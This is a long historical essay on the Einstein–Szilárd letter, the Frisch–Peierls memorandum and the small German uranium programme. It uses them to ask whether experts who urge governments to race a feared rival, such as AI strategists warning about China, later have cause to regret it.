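# Scientists who urged governments to race a feared rival and later regretted it, from the atomic bomb to AI

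## Fission, the refugee physicists and the German bomb programme

In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists, most of them refugees from Nazi rule, warned the American and British governments that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their warnings helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Germany never came close to having one. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Several of the scientists who had given the warnings, or had joined the project because of them, opposed using the bombs on Japan or later said they regretted their part.

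Some AI researchers and strategists warn the American government about Chinese progress in AI, and others respond by citing the atomic physicists. In *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people worried about catastrophic risk from AI, Belfield argues that the physicists raced an opponent who was not racing, and that AI experts could do the same with China. How good the comparison is depends on what Germany was doing, what the physicists could know of it, and what each of them came to regret.

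### How a uranium bomb works

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons (the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei) and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Hahn consulted his former colleague Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist in exile in Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission releases a very large amount of energy for a single atom. In March 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported that fission also releases several neutrons.

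Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, after eighty doublings the number of splitting nuclei is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, all eighty doublings take about a millionth of a second.

Only 0.7% of ordinary uranium is uranium-235, the form that neutrons split easily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them. A uranium bomb therefore requires nearly pure uranium-235. Because the two forms are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%, engineers have to repeat any separation process many times.

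The size of the lump also matters, because in a small one too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, until it reaches the critical mass, where enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going. Most physicists in 1939 assumed the critical mass would be tons. In 1940 Frisch and his colleague Rudolf Peierls calculated that for pure uranium-235 it was about one pound, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* (2025). Their figure was much too low, but it made a bomb seem like something a government could build. By mid-August 1945 the Americans had made about 70 kg of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

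A reactor runs the same chain reaction under control. It can use ordinary uranium if a second material, such as heavy water or very pure graphite, slows the neutrons, since slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A bomb uses fast neutrons, but a reactor can produce material for one. When uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, it forms plutonium, a new element that can also fuel a bomb and that chemists can extract without separating isotopes. So a country doing reactor research could be seeking electricity, ship engines or a bomb.

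### The physicists and their reasons for fearing Germany

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian who had worked in Berlin until 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September, five years before fission was discovered, and kept the idea secret. Albert Einstein, who was born in Germany and by then world-famous, had settled in the United States. He signed Szilárd's warning but never worked on the bomb. Frisch, an Austrian, was in England when war broke out and stayed there. Peierls, born in Berlin, was studying in England in 1933 when Hitler removed Jews from academic posts, and he did not go back.

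James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, resigned his chair at Göttingen in 1933 in protest at the same dismissals. During the war he worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab), one of the Manhattan Project's main sites. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, moved to Liverpool shortly before the war and later went to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team.

The refugee physicists had particular grounds for fearing Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. Many of the refugees had trained at German universities, and Peierls had studied under Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics who had stayed in Germany. The refugees also had direct experience of the regime that would control any German bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, the American nuclear strategist who leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in a passage that Belfield quotes that the scientists saw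 no reason why Germany should lose its lead, and dreaded even a temporary German monopoly.

Mark Walker, a historian of the German bomb programme, calls it one of the most important developments in recent history because of how others perceived it. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), he finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a speculative weapon without the German programme and credible reports of it.

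### What the German programme turned out to be

The German programme also began with letters. In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck told Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, that fission might yield a powerful explosive, and two physicists at Göttingen wrote to the research ministry about the new source of energy. In an interview after the war, Harteck said he had written because there was no support for science in those days (Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*). On 15 June, before war began in September, Army Ordnance founded a nuclear section under the physicist Kurt Diebner. It was the first military office for nuclear power anywhere.

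Diebner called leading scientists to Berlin that month, and they assigned Heisenberg to set out the theory. His December 1939 report concluded that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium with heavy water or very pure carbon, and that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235. He thought that producing it, if it was possible at all, would take an enormous technical effort.

The work stayed small after that. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people across 22 institutes in 12 cities, and estimate that the work cost about 10 million Reichsmarks over six years, a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the share is closer to a five-hundredth, which is still very small.

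The programme's fate was decided between December 1941 and June 1942. The invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and the army came under pressure to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. A uranium weapon would take longer, so Army Ordnance handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency. On 4 June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists. According to HistoryNet, Heisenberg said the large cyclotrons (particle accelerators) he wanted would take at least two years just to build, and when Speer offered the means, Heisenberg replied that German physicists lacked the experience and would have to start with a small one. Speer concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war.

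The research continued, and in a short account for the Deutsches Museum, Walker writes that it had strong support from Speer afterwards. But Germany turned down a crash programme, a state-backed effort to build the weapon as fast as possible at very high cost. Belfield attributes this decision to Hitler, while Walker, like Popp and de Klerk, attributes it mainly to Army Ordnance and Speer. The Americans were meanwhile moving towards such a programme. In a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) notes that in the same few months the Germans judged a bomb too difficult to finish during the war, while the Allies judged that it might decide a long one.

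The German officials themselves gave time as the reason. The materials and manpower required made the time estimate worse. The American record gives a fair idea of what Germany would have needed, and *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses it for comparison. By the end of the war, the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were drawing close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States, which produced about three times as much electricity as Germany. Some 485,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project by August 1945. Germany made about 13,700 kg of uranium metal in the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100,000 kg.

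Yet Germany could pay for a very large weapons project. Speer started the V-2 rocket programme, which cost about two billion marks, only after he had given up on the bomb. The American plutonium works cost roughly half as much as the V-2. For this reason, Popp and colleagues treat the two kinds of bomb separately. They hold that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that it could barely conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940. At that time, Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for a new weapon.

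The German programme's remaining work in 1945 was a reactor experiment in a cavern at Haigerloch in southern Germany. It had not yet sustained a chain reaction when an American team reached it on 23 April. It contained about 1,400 kg of heavy water, compared with about 6,300 kg in the first American heavy-water reactor, which ran at 300 kilowatts. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, so even the American reactor would have needed some seventy years to produce the 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) adds that the Allies saw what they expected to see and at first took the Haigerloch apparatus for a poor attempt at a bomb.

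### Where historians disagree

Nobody in this literature claims that Germany had a production programme. The quarrel is about whether its scientists wanted one.

Much of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. After the news of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, suggested that they had failed because the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said at once that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, privately said it was absurd to claim this of all of them. Heisenberg said he had been glad at heart to be working on a reactor and not a bomb, but he also gave a more practical reason, saying that in early 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Walker thinks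 the scientists were collectively constructing a legend in these conversations.

In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker later said they had gone to seek Bohr's help in persuading physicists on all sides not to build bombs. Walker considers this account part of the same legend. He thinks Heisenberg was trying to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared American bombs falling on Germany.

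Popp and de Klerk take nearly the opposite line. They argue that the scientists, and even Army Ordnance, held back on purpose to avoid attracting political interest in a bomb. They infer this mostly from the absence of research on plutonium and the physics of an explosion, and of any real push even for a working reactor. These gaps are real and need explaining, but low priority, lack of money and lack of interest would leave the same gaps, so the inference to a motive is weak. Writing again with Reed in 2026, they were more careful and said that we will never know the scientists' reasons. They still reject Walker's judgement that the Germans worked as hard as they could with what they had, and maintain that Germany never started a bomb programme.

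Physicists and historians also disagree about how much Heisenberg understood. Physics World reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the American investigation in 1944 and 1945, concluded that the Germans had not grasped how a bomb works, and that the historian Paul Lawrence Rose later agreed. Heisenberg's lecture to officials in February 1942, published in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), shows that he knew in outline how to obtain the explosive material. But his first attempt at Farm Hall to explain the Hiroshima bomb was badly wrong. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901–1976)*, Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, took this error as proof that Heisenberg had never worked on a bomb, since he could have found the critical mass had he tried. Bethe's reading seems the simplest, because it explains Heisenberg's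 ignorance without assuming that he was either incompetent or a secret resister.

Belfield lists, among the reasons for the German decision of 1942, that Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. This story deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it rests on one man's recollection, in a memoir Speer published long after the war. *The fear of setting the planet on fire with a nuclear weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes a passage in which Speer recalls that Heisenberg gave no final answer when Speer asked whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and that Hitler disliked the thought of the earth becoming "a glowing star". Speer does not give this worry as a reason for the decision in that passage.

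### Timeline, 1938 to 1945

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find the evidence of fission in Berlin |
| March 1939 | Joliot-Curie reports that fission releases further neutrons |
| June 1939 | German Army Ordnance founds its nuclear section |
| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter of warning to President Roosevelt |
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland; Diebner assembles the uranium scientists |
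| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum for the British government |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an American atomic programme |
| December 1941 | The German army begins to withdraw from uranium research |
| June 1942 | Speer concludes that Germany cannot have a bomb during the war |
| August 1942 | The United States formally establishes the Manhattan Project |
| December 1942 | The first self-sustaining chain reaction takes place in Chicago |
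| Late 1944 | Allied investigators find no German bomb programme; Rotblat leaves Los Alamos |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| June and July 1945 | Met Lab scientists write the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition; the United States tests a plutonium bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

### Three things called regret

Belfield writes that Einstein described his involvement as the greatest mistake of his life. That involvement was limited to a letter, whereas Szilárd wrote letters, spent years on the project and then tried to prevent an attack on Japan without warning. Using the single word "regret" for what both men felt obscures important differences between them.

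A scientist may regret having given the warning, believing that he should have kept quiet in 1939 or 1940, or that he would have done so had he known how little Germany was doing. He may instead regret how the American government used the bomb in 1945, and still think the original alarm was correct. Or he may regret having stayed on the project after its first purpose had gone, which is a judgement on his own conduct in 1944 and 1945 and leaves open whether he was right to join. Rotblat's departure shows that a scientist could leave the project.

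Any of these can occur without the others. Only regret over the warning itself bears directly on whether an expert who fears a rival's progress should warn the government.

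## The Einstein–Szilárd letter of 1939

When Szilárd learned of fission, he first tried to keep the Germans from finding out its consequences. After that failed, he planned to warn Belgium about its uranium. That plan became a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Einstein and dated 2 August 1939. The letter is more tentative than its reputation suggests. It gives two pieces of information about Germany and does not request a bomb.

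### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilárd had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty, because in Britain only the government could keep a patent secret. In *Reminiscences* (1968), which he taped around 1960, he says he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In January 1939 Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told him that uranium splits. Szilárd guessed at once that the fragments would give off neutrons, and he wanted physicists outside Germany to keep quiet about it.

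Szilárd approached Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, through Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilárd asked him to explain, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it is the chance of dying. Szilárd thought the exchange showed from the first day how he and Fermi differed. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

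On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but said only that he might send a cable later if physicists in America decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission and did not mention secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that weeks passed with no cable, and the French team assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea. On 18 March the team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

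Szilárd already knew that fission released neutrons. He had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons in one afternoon at Columbia. Fermi's group found them by a different method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted a majority vote. When the French note arrived, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. The Columbia physicists put it at about two, and the true value is about 2.5.

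The cable finally went out on 31 March, signed by Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban. It proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed to withhold future papers.

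Joliot replied on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had been reporting on the Carnegie group's neutrons since February. Szilárd answered that those were delayed neutrons, a harmless by-product that appears some seconds after fission. Joliot considered this and cabled that he now favoured publishing. In a letter of 19 April he accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. According to Weart, the French physicists later recalled less lofty reasons for publishing as well. As far as they knew, the pact came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to it. They also needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.

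The Columbia papers appeared in mid-April. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that August, Szilárd blamed the failure of the secrecy scheme on the "negative attitude of certain French laboratories". He was fairer to the French in his recollections. Rabi had warned him that everybody else in the Columbia group opposed secrecy, and George Pegram, the head of the department, decided in favour of publishing partly because Rabi wrongly believed that the results had already leaked to Illinois. Joliot's refusal left the scheme without one of the few laboratories that mattered, but it already had little support in Szilárd's own department.

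Silence probably would not have kept much from Germany for long. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and a physicist with a good neutron source could repeat the Columbia experiment in a day. But Harteck and the two Göttingen physicists wrote to their government in April, the month after the French note, so a pact of silence might have delayed the German programme by some months.

### How the letter was made

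Wigner thought the neutron results too serious for physicists to handle alone. That spring he telephoned Charles Edison at the Navy Department, and Fermi went to Washington to brief a naval committee, with no result. In early July Szilárd's calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look very promising. He asked the Navy for money and learned that it had almost no way to support such research. Fermi, away for the summer, answered Szilárd's letters coolly, and Pegram saw nothing useful to do before the autumn. Szilárd says these two reactions led him to go to the government on his own.

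The graphite calculation also made Szilárd and Wigner fear that Germany might buy uranium from the Congo, where Belgium controlled vast quantities of it. Szilárd remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so Wigner drove him to Long Island, where Einstein was spending the summer. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction but quickly saw what it implied. He was reluctant to write to the Queen and offered instead to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew. Wigner insisted that the State Department be given two weeks to object. According to Not Even Past, Einstein dictated a draft to Wigner in German.

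Szilárd felt uneasy about this plan and asked Gustav Stolper, a refugee who had published an economic journal in Berlin, how to approach the American government. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs said the government departments were no use, but he offered to deliver a letter to the president in person if Einstein wrote one.

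On 30 July Szilárd went back to Long Island, this time with Teller driving, and Einstein agreed. Szilárd then wrote a short version and a long one, since none of them knew how long a letter about uranium the president would read, and Einstein signed the long one. In *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), Szilárd's biographer says the typist was sure Szilárd was mad when he dictated a letter to the president about a powerful new bomb and told her to sign it "Albert Einstein".

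Szilárd gave Sachs the letter and his own memorandum on 15 August. Germany invaded Poland two weeks later, and Sachs could not get an appointment with Roosevelt until 11 October, when Szilárd, Wigner and Teller were about to look for another messenger. Accounts of the meeting differ. According to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter*, Sachs read the letter aloud and added comments. *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says he gave his own summary instead, covering nuclear power and medicine before bombs. Lanouette describes a fumbled first visit and a reading the next day. Roosevelt reportedly replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," a danger Einstein's letter addressed only in its last paragraph.

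### The technical claim

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein was far more confident about a chain reaction than about a bomb. He wrote that it was "almost certain" that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future and generate vast amounts of power. He considered it "conceivable – though much less certain" that this could also produce extremely powerful bombs. He added that one bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the land around it, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

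The letter describes a bomb carried by boat because physicists were still thinking of tons of ordinary uranium rather than separated uranium-235. Szilárd's memorandum describes a further difficulty that the letter omits. All the experiments so far had dealt with chain reactions that run on slow neutrons, and physicists did not yet know whether fast ones would work. If they did, he wrote, it would be easy to build extremely dangerous bombs. That was a fair account of what physicists knew in August 1939, and Roosevelt would have been better informed if Einstein's letter had included it.

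Einstein's letter made too strong a claim in calling a chain reaction "almost certain" in the immediate future. In his covering note to Sachs, Szilárd called an early success only "probable", and by late October he was more cautious still. In a memorandum to the government's new uranium committee, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilárd (1939) estimated that the experiment might take 100 metric tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, and said that nobody could forecast the outcome with any assurance. The experiment succeeded in December 1942, more than three years after Einstein's letter.

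### The evidence about Germany

Einstein ended the letter with the very little he knew about Germany. He wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this was because the son of the German under-secretary of state, von Weizsäcker, worked at an institute in Berlin where physicists were repeating some of the American work on uranium. The son, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was a close colleague of Heisenberg.

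Germany's halt to sales of Czechoslovak uranium ore was the better evidence, since it was a state action involving the one material that a chain reaction required. But Einstein gave no source for it, and a government could have had other reasons for keeping the ore. Until then, companies had mined uranium ore mainly for its radium, which doctors used. In the memorandum he sent with the letter, Szilárd proposed that the United States acquire a large stock of Congo ore and, if anyone asked, say that it wanted the radium. A foreign observer could not have told from such a purchase, or from Germany's halt to sales, whether the ore was meant for medicine, power or a bomb.

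Weizsäcker's family connection was weaker evidence. His father held high office, so news of fission could reach the German government quickly. Einstein wrote only that this "might perhaps" explain the early halt in sales, and he had no evidence that father and son had discussed uranium. There was nothing sinister in the experiments either. Fermi had told Joliot in February that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on the problem.

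Together, the two facts suggested that Germany had able people working on uranium and might be taking an official interest in it. This was correct. Army Ordnance had founded its nuclear section in June, though nothing in the letter suggests that Einstein or Szilárd had heard of it. A German history website that reproduces the letter says the physicists knew of German plans to develop a nuclear bomb, but the letter mentions no such plans.

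### What Einstein asked for

Popular accounts often misstate the letter's requests too. *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the letter as an attempt to warn that the United States should begin its own nuclear weapons research immediately, but the full text printed underneath contains no such demand. Time similarly describes Einstein as urging the country to begin work on its own atomic weapons.

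Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists working on chain reactions. This person would inform government departments and make recommendations, especially about securing uranium ore for the United States. He would also help speed up experiments that the universities were paying for out of their ordinary budgets. He would raise any money they needed from private donors he knew, and industrial laboratories might lend equipment.

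Szilárd says they meant to ask the government only for its blessing and to raise funds from foundations afterwards. He had not yet decided whether the work belonged with government or industry. On 16 October, five days after Sachs saw Roosevelt, he asked a research director at Union Carbide to lend about $2,000 worth of graphite. The director said he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company would only sell the graphite.

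Szilárd and Wigner first went to Einstein to stop Belgium from selling uranium to Germany. In his later letter to Roosevelt, Einstein named the Congo as the most important source of ore and asked the president to secure a supply for America, but did not ask him to keep the ore from anyone else.

### The Advisory Committee on Uranium

Roosevelt responded on about the scale Einstein had proposed. He set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer from the Army and one from the Navy. The committee met on 21 October 1939. Szilárd, Wigner and Teller attended, but Fermi refused to come because of a dispute with the Navy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

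Money came up almost by accident, when Teller passed on the opinion of an absent colleague, Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution, that it would be impossible to spend more than $15,000 on the research. The Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, then asked how much they wanted. Szilárd said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that might follow. In reply, Adamson lectured them at length, saying that a new weapon usually needed two wars to prove itself and that troop morale, rather than weapons, won wars. Wigner politely remarked that in that case somebody should look at cutting the Army's budget. Adamson told him they could have their $2,000.

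The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. Its report mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to the physicist Henry Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the project. The physicists then heard nothing for months. On 20 February 1940, Briggs reported the first transfer of funds, $6,000 from the Army and Navy. The Manhattan Project later spent about $2 billion.

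The letter did not start a race right away, and Szilárd called this period the most curious of his life. He had assumed that people would take an interest once he showed that fission releases neutrons. Fermi had no graphite to measure, so he turned to cosmic rays. Szilárd later found it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 to the spring of 1940.

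### The letter of March 1940

Early in 1940 Szilárd read a new paper by Joliot, whose mixture of uranium and water had come close to a chain reaction. He concluded that replacing the water with graphite would produce one. Fermi, asked what he thought of the paper, said "Not much." Szilárd went back to Einstein, and they decided to pressure the government. Szilárd would submit a paper describing a working graphite reactor to the *Physical Review* and let it be published unless the government asked him not to and took some action.

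Einstein wrote to Sachs on 7 March, and Sachs forwarded the letter on 15 March. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), an online collection, nevertheless labels it Einstein's second letter to the president. Near the end, Einstein mentioned that the papers would appear in print unless someone held them up. Lanouette calls this blackmail. It was probably a bluff, since Szilárd had asked the editor of the *Physical Review* to delay publication when he submitted the paper, and the journal never printed it.

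Einstein now had more substantial news from Germany than in 1939. He had learned that German interest in uranium had grown since the war began and that the research was being done in great secrecy. The government had taken over a second institute in Berlin, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics, and put its director on leave. A group of physicists under Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was working on uranium there with chemists.

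This was much better evidence of a state programme. A government that takes over a physics institute in wartime and hides the work must think the work could matter. Einstein seems to have named the wrong leader, since Diebner headed the army's section, but he was right that a programme existed. He still had no evidence of whether the Germans wanted a bomb or a reactor, or how much they were spending. The secrecy did not settle either question, since Szilárd had spent a year urging American physicists to keep their work secret when he had only a few thousand dollars and no bomb project.

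Roosevelt asked for another meeting of the committee. Briggs at first proposed excluding Szilárd and Fermi for reasons of secrecy, even though the secret work was largely theirs, and Sachs lost his temper. Both scientists attended the meeting at the end of April. About two days earlier, Einstein had sent another letter, supporting a nonprofit body that could raise public and private money and work faster than universities and government departments. He was still not asking for a government weapons programme.

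Meanwhile the secrecy campaign revived, and this time it worked. With the $6,000, Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Szilárd asked him not to publish the result. Fermi thought this absurd and was furious, but Pegram took Szilárd's side. Withholding the figure may have mattered a good deal. Lanouette says the Germans tested commercial graphite, which contains traces of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, for which they depended on a single plant in Norway. If Fermi had published, they would have had reason to check their own measurement.

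In May, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner pointed out to Szilárd that a uranium reactor should produce the element later named plutonium. Physicists kept this idea out of print as well. Szilárd had spent a year promoting a reactor whose connection with a bomb was, in Einstein's words, "much less certain." Turner's idea provided a connection, and Szilárd's sense of urgency grew.

The letter had little effect in Washington. On 15 June 1940 Briggs brought the physicists together as a special advisory group and told them at the start that it would dissolve when the meeting ended. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars on uranium and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that the advisers had included foreigners and recent citizens. Wigner wrote politely that he would gladly do any defence work for the government except on uranium.

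Szilárd says the work then stood still for about six months. In November he joined Columbia's payroll at $4,000 a year, under a new $40,000 government contract. Officials had ordered Harold Urey, the chemist in charge of separating uranium-235, not to discuss with Szilárd or Fermi whether large-scale separation was possible. As a result, Szilárd writes, no physicist in America could tell the government that a uranium-235 bomb was practical, and the project stayed a low priority until British physicists told it so.

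## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940

Frisch and Peierls began the British case for a uranium-235 bomb with a memorandum they wrote at the University of Birmingham in March 1940. They estimated the critical mass at one pound and argued that Britain should start production at once in case Germany was doing the same, though they admitted they had no information that it was.

### What if the uranium-235 were separated?

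Frisch and Peierls had time to think about uranium because Britain classed them as enemy aliens. Officials let them work on nuclear physics because they considered it less sensitive than radar, according to Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass of a fast-neutron chain reaction, but he put no numbers into it. He apparently did not think of a bomb of pure uranium-235 until Frisch raised it, according to the American Physical Society's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*.

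Frisch knew that Bohr had identified uranium-235 as the form that splits readily. Around February 1940 he asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235, as Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

Until then, most of the arguments against a bomb had concerned ordinary uranium, in which a chain reaction needs slow neutrons. In the technical part of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) explained why such a reaction makes a poor explosive. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to find a nucleus. In that time the hot uranium bursts its container and expands, so the neutrons escape and the reaction stops after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives would. A chain reaction in pure uranium-235 doesn't need slow neutrons. Each neutron would split a nucleus within about three billionths of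 a second, so much of the energy would be released before the metal had time to expand.

### The calculation

The critical radius depends on the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The mean free path equals 1/(*nσ*), where *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and *σ* is the cross-section, the effective target area of one nucleus. Physicists measure cross-sections in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ cm².

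Frisch and Peierls took the density of uranium metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre. They assumed a fission cross-section of 10 barns, which gave neutrons a mean free path of 2.6 cm. They also assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and that neutrons hardly ever bounce off a nucleus without splitting it. Peierls's formula then put the critical radius at 0.8 of the mean free path, or 2.1 cm. A uranium sphere of that radius is the size of a golf ball and weighs about 600 grams.

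For the energy released before the metal flies apart, they made a rough calculation and got

*E* ≈ 0.2 *M* (*r*²/*τ*²) (√(*r*/*r*₀) − 1)

where *M* is the mass, *r* the radius, *r*₀ the critical radius, and *τ* the time in which the number of neutrons grows about 2.7 times, here four billionths of a second. A sphere of twice the critical radius weighs 4.7 kg, and the formula gives it 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, about a tenth of all the fission energy in the metal. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, convert this to about 10,000 tons of TNT, within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs. They also found that Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman's formula of 1943, worked out at Los Alamos, has the same form and differs only in its numerical factor. Many reprints of the memorandum give an energy a hundred times too large, which Lestone and Rosen trace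 to a copying error.

Frisch and Peierls loosely described the yield of a 5 kg bomb as equivalent to several thousand tons of dynamite, but their summary for officials gave only 1,000 tons. A 1 kg bomb would release about 1/500 as much energy because it would be barely above the critical size.

Frisch and Peierls proposed separating the uranium-235 by thermal diffusion, a method developed by the German chemist Klaus Clusius. A gas containing uranium fills the narrow gap between a hot surface and a cold one. The lighter molecules gather near the hot surface, where the gas rises, so the gas at the top becomes richer in uranium-235. One tube 150 cm long would produce a difference of about 40% in concentration between its ends. They estimated that a plant would need about 100,000 tubes to produce 100 grams of 90% pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it could supply a 5 kg bomb in about seven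 weeks.

### Why the critical mass was too small

The modern value for a bare sphere is about 46 kg, nearly eighty times what Frisch and Peierls calculated. A real 5 kg sphere would not have exploded at all. Mark Chadwick sets their assumptions beside later ones:

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
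| MAUD Committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

Frisch and Peierls used a fission cross-section about eight times too large, and in their calculation the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of that number. Correcting it alone gives a critical mass of more than 300 kg, so there must also have been an error in the other direction. The main one was their neglect of scattering. Neutrons that bounce off nuclei take longer to leave the metal and have more chances to cause fission, which lowers the critical mass. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) identifies both the cross-section and the neglect of scattering as wrong. Their density of 15 was also too low (the true figure is about 19), which raised the estimate. An unsigned 1994 note in one reprint of *The Frisch-Peierls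 Memorandum* gives the cross-section as only about three times too high, which does not fit the modern data.

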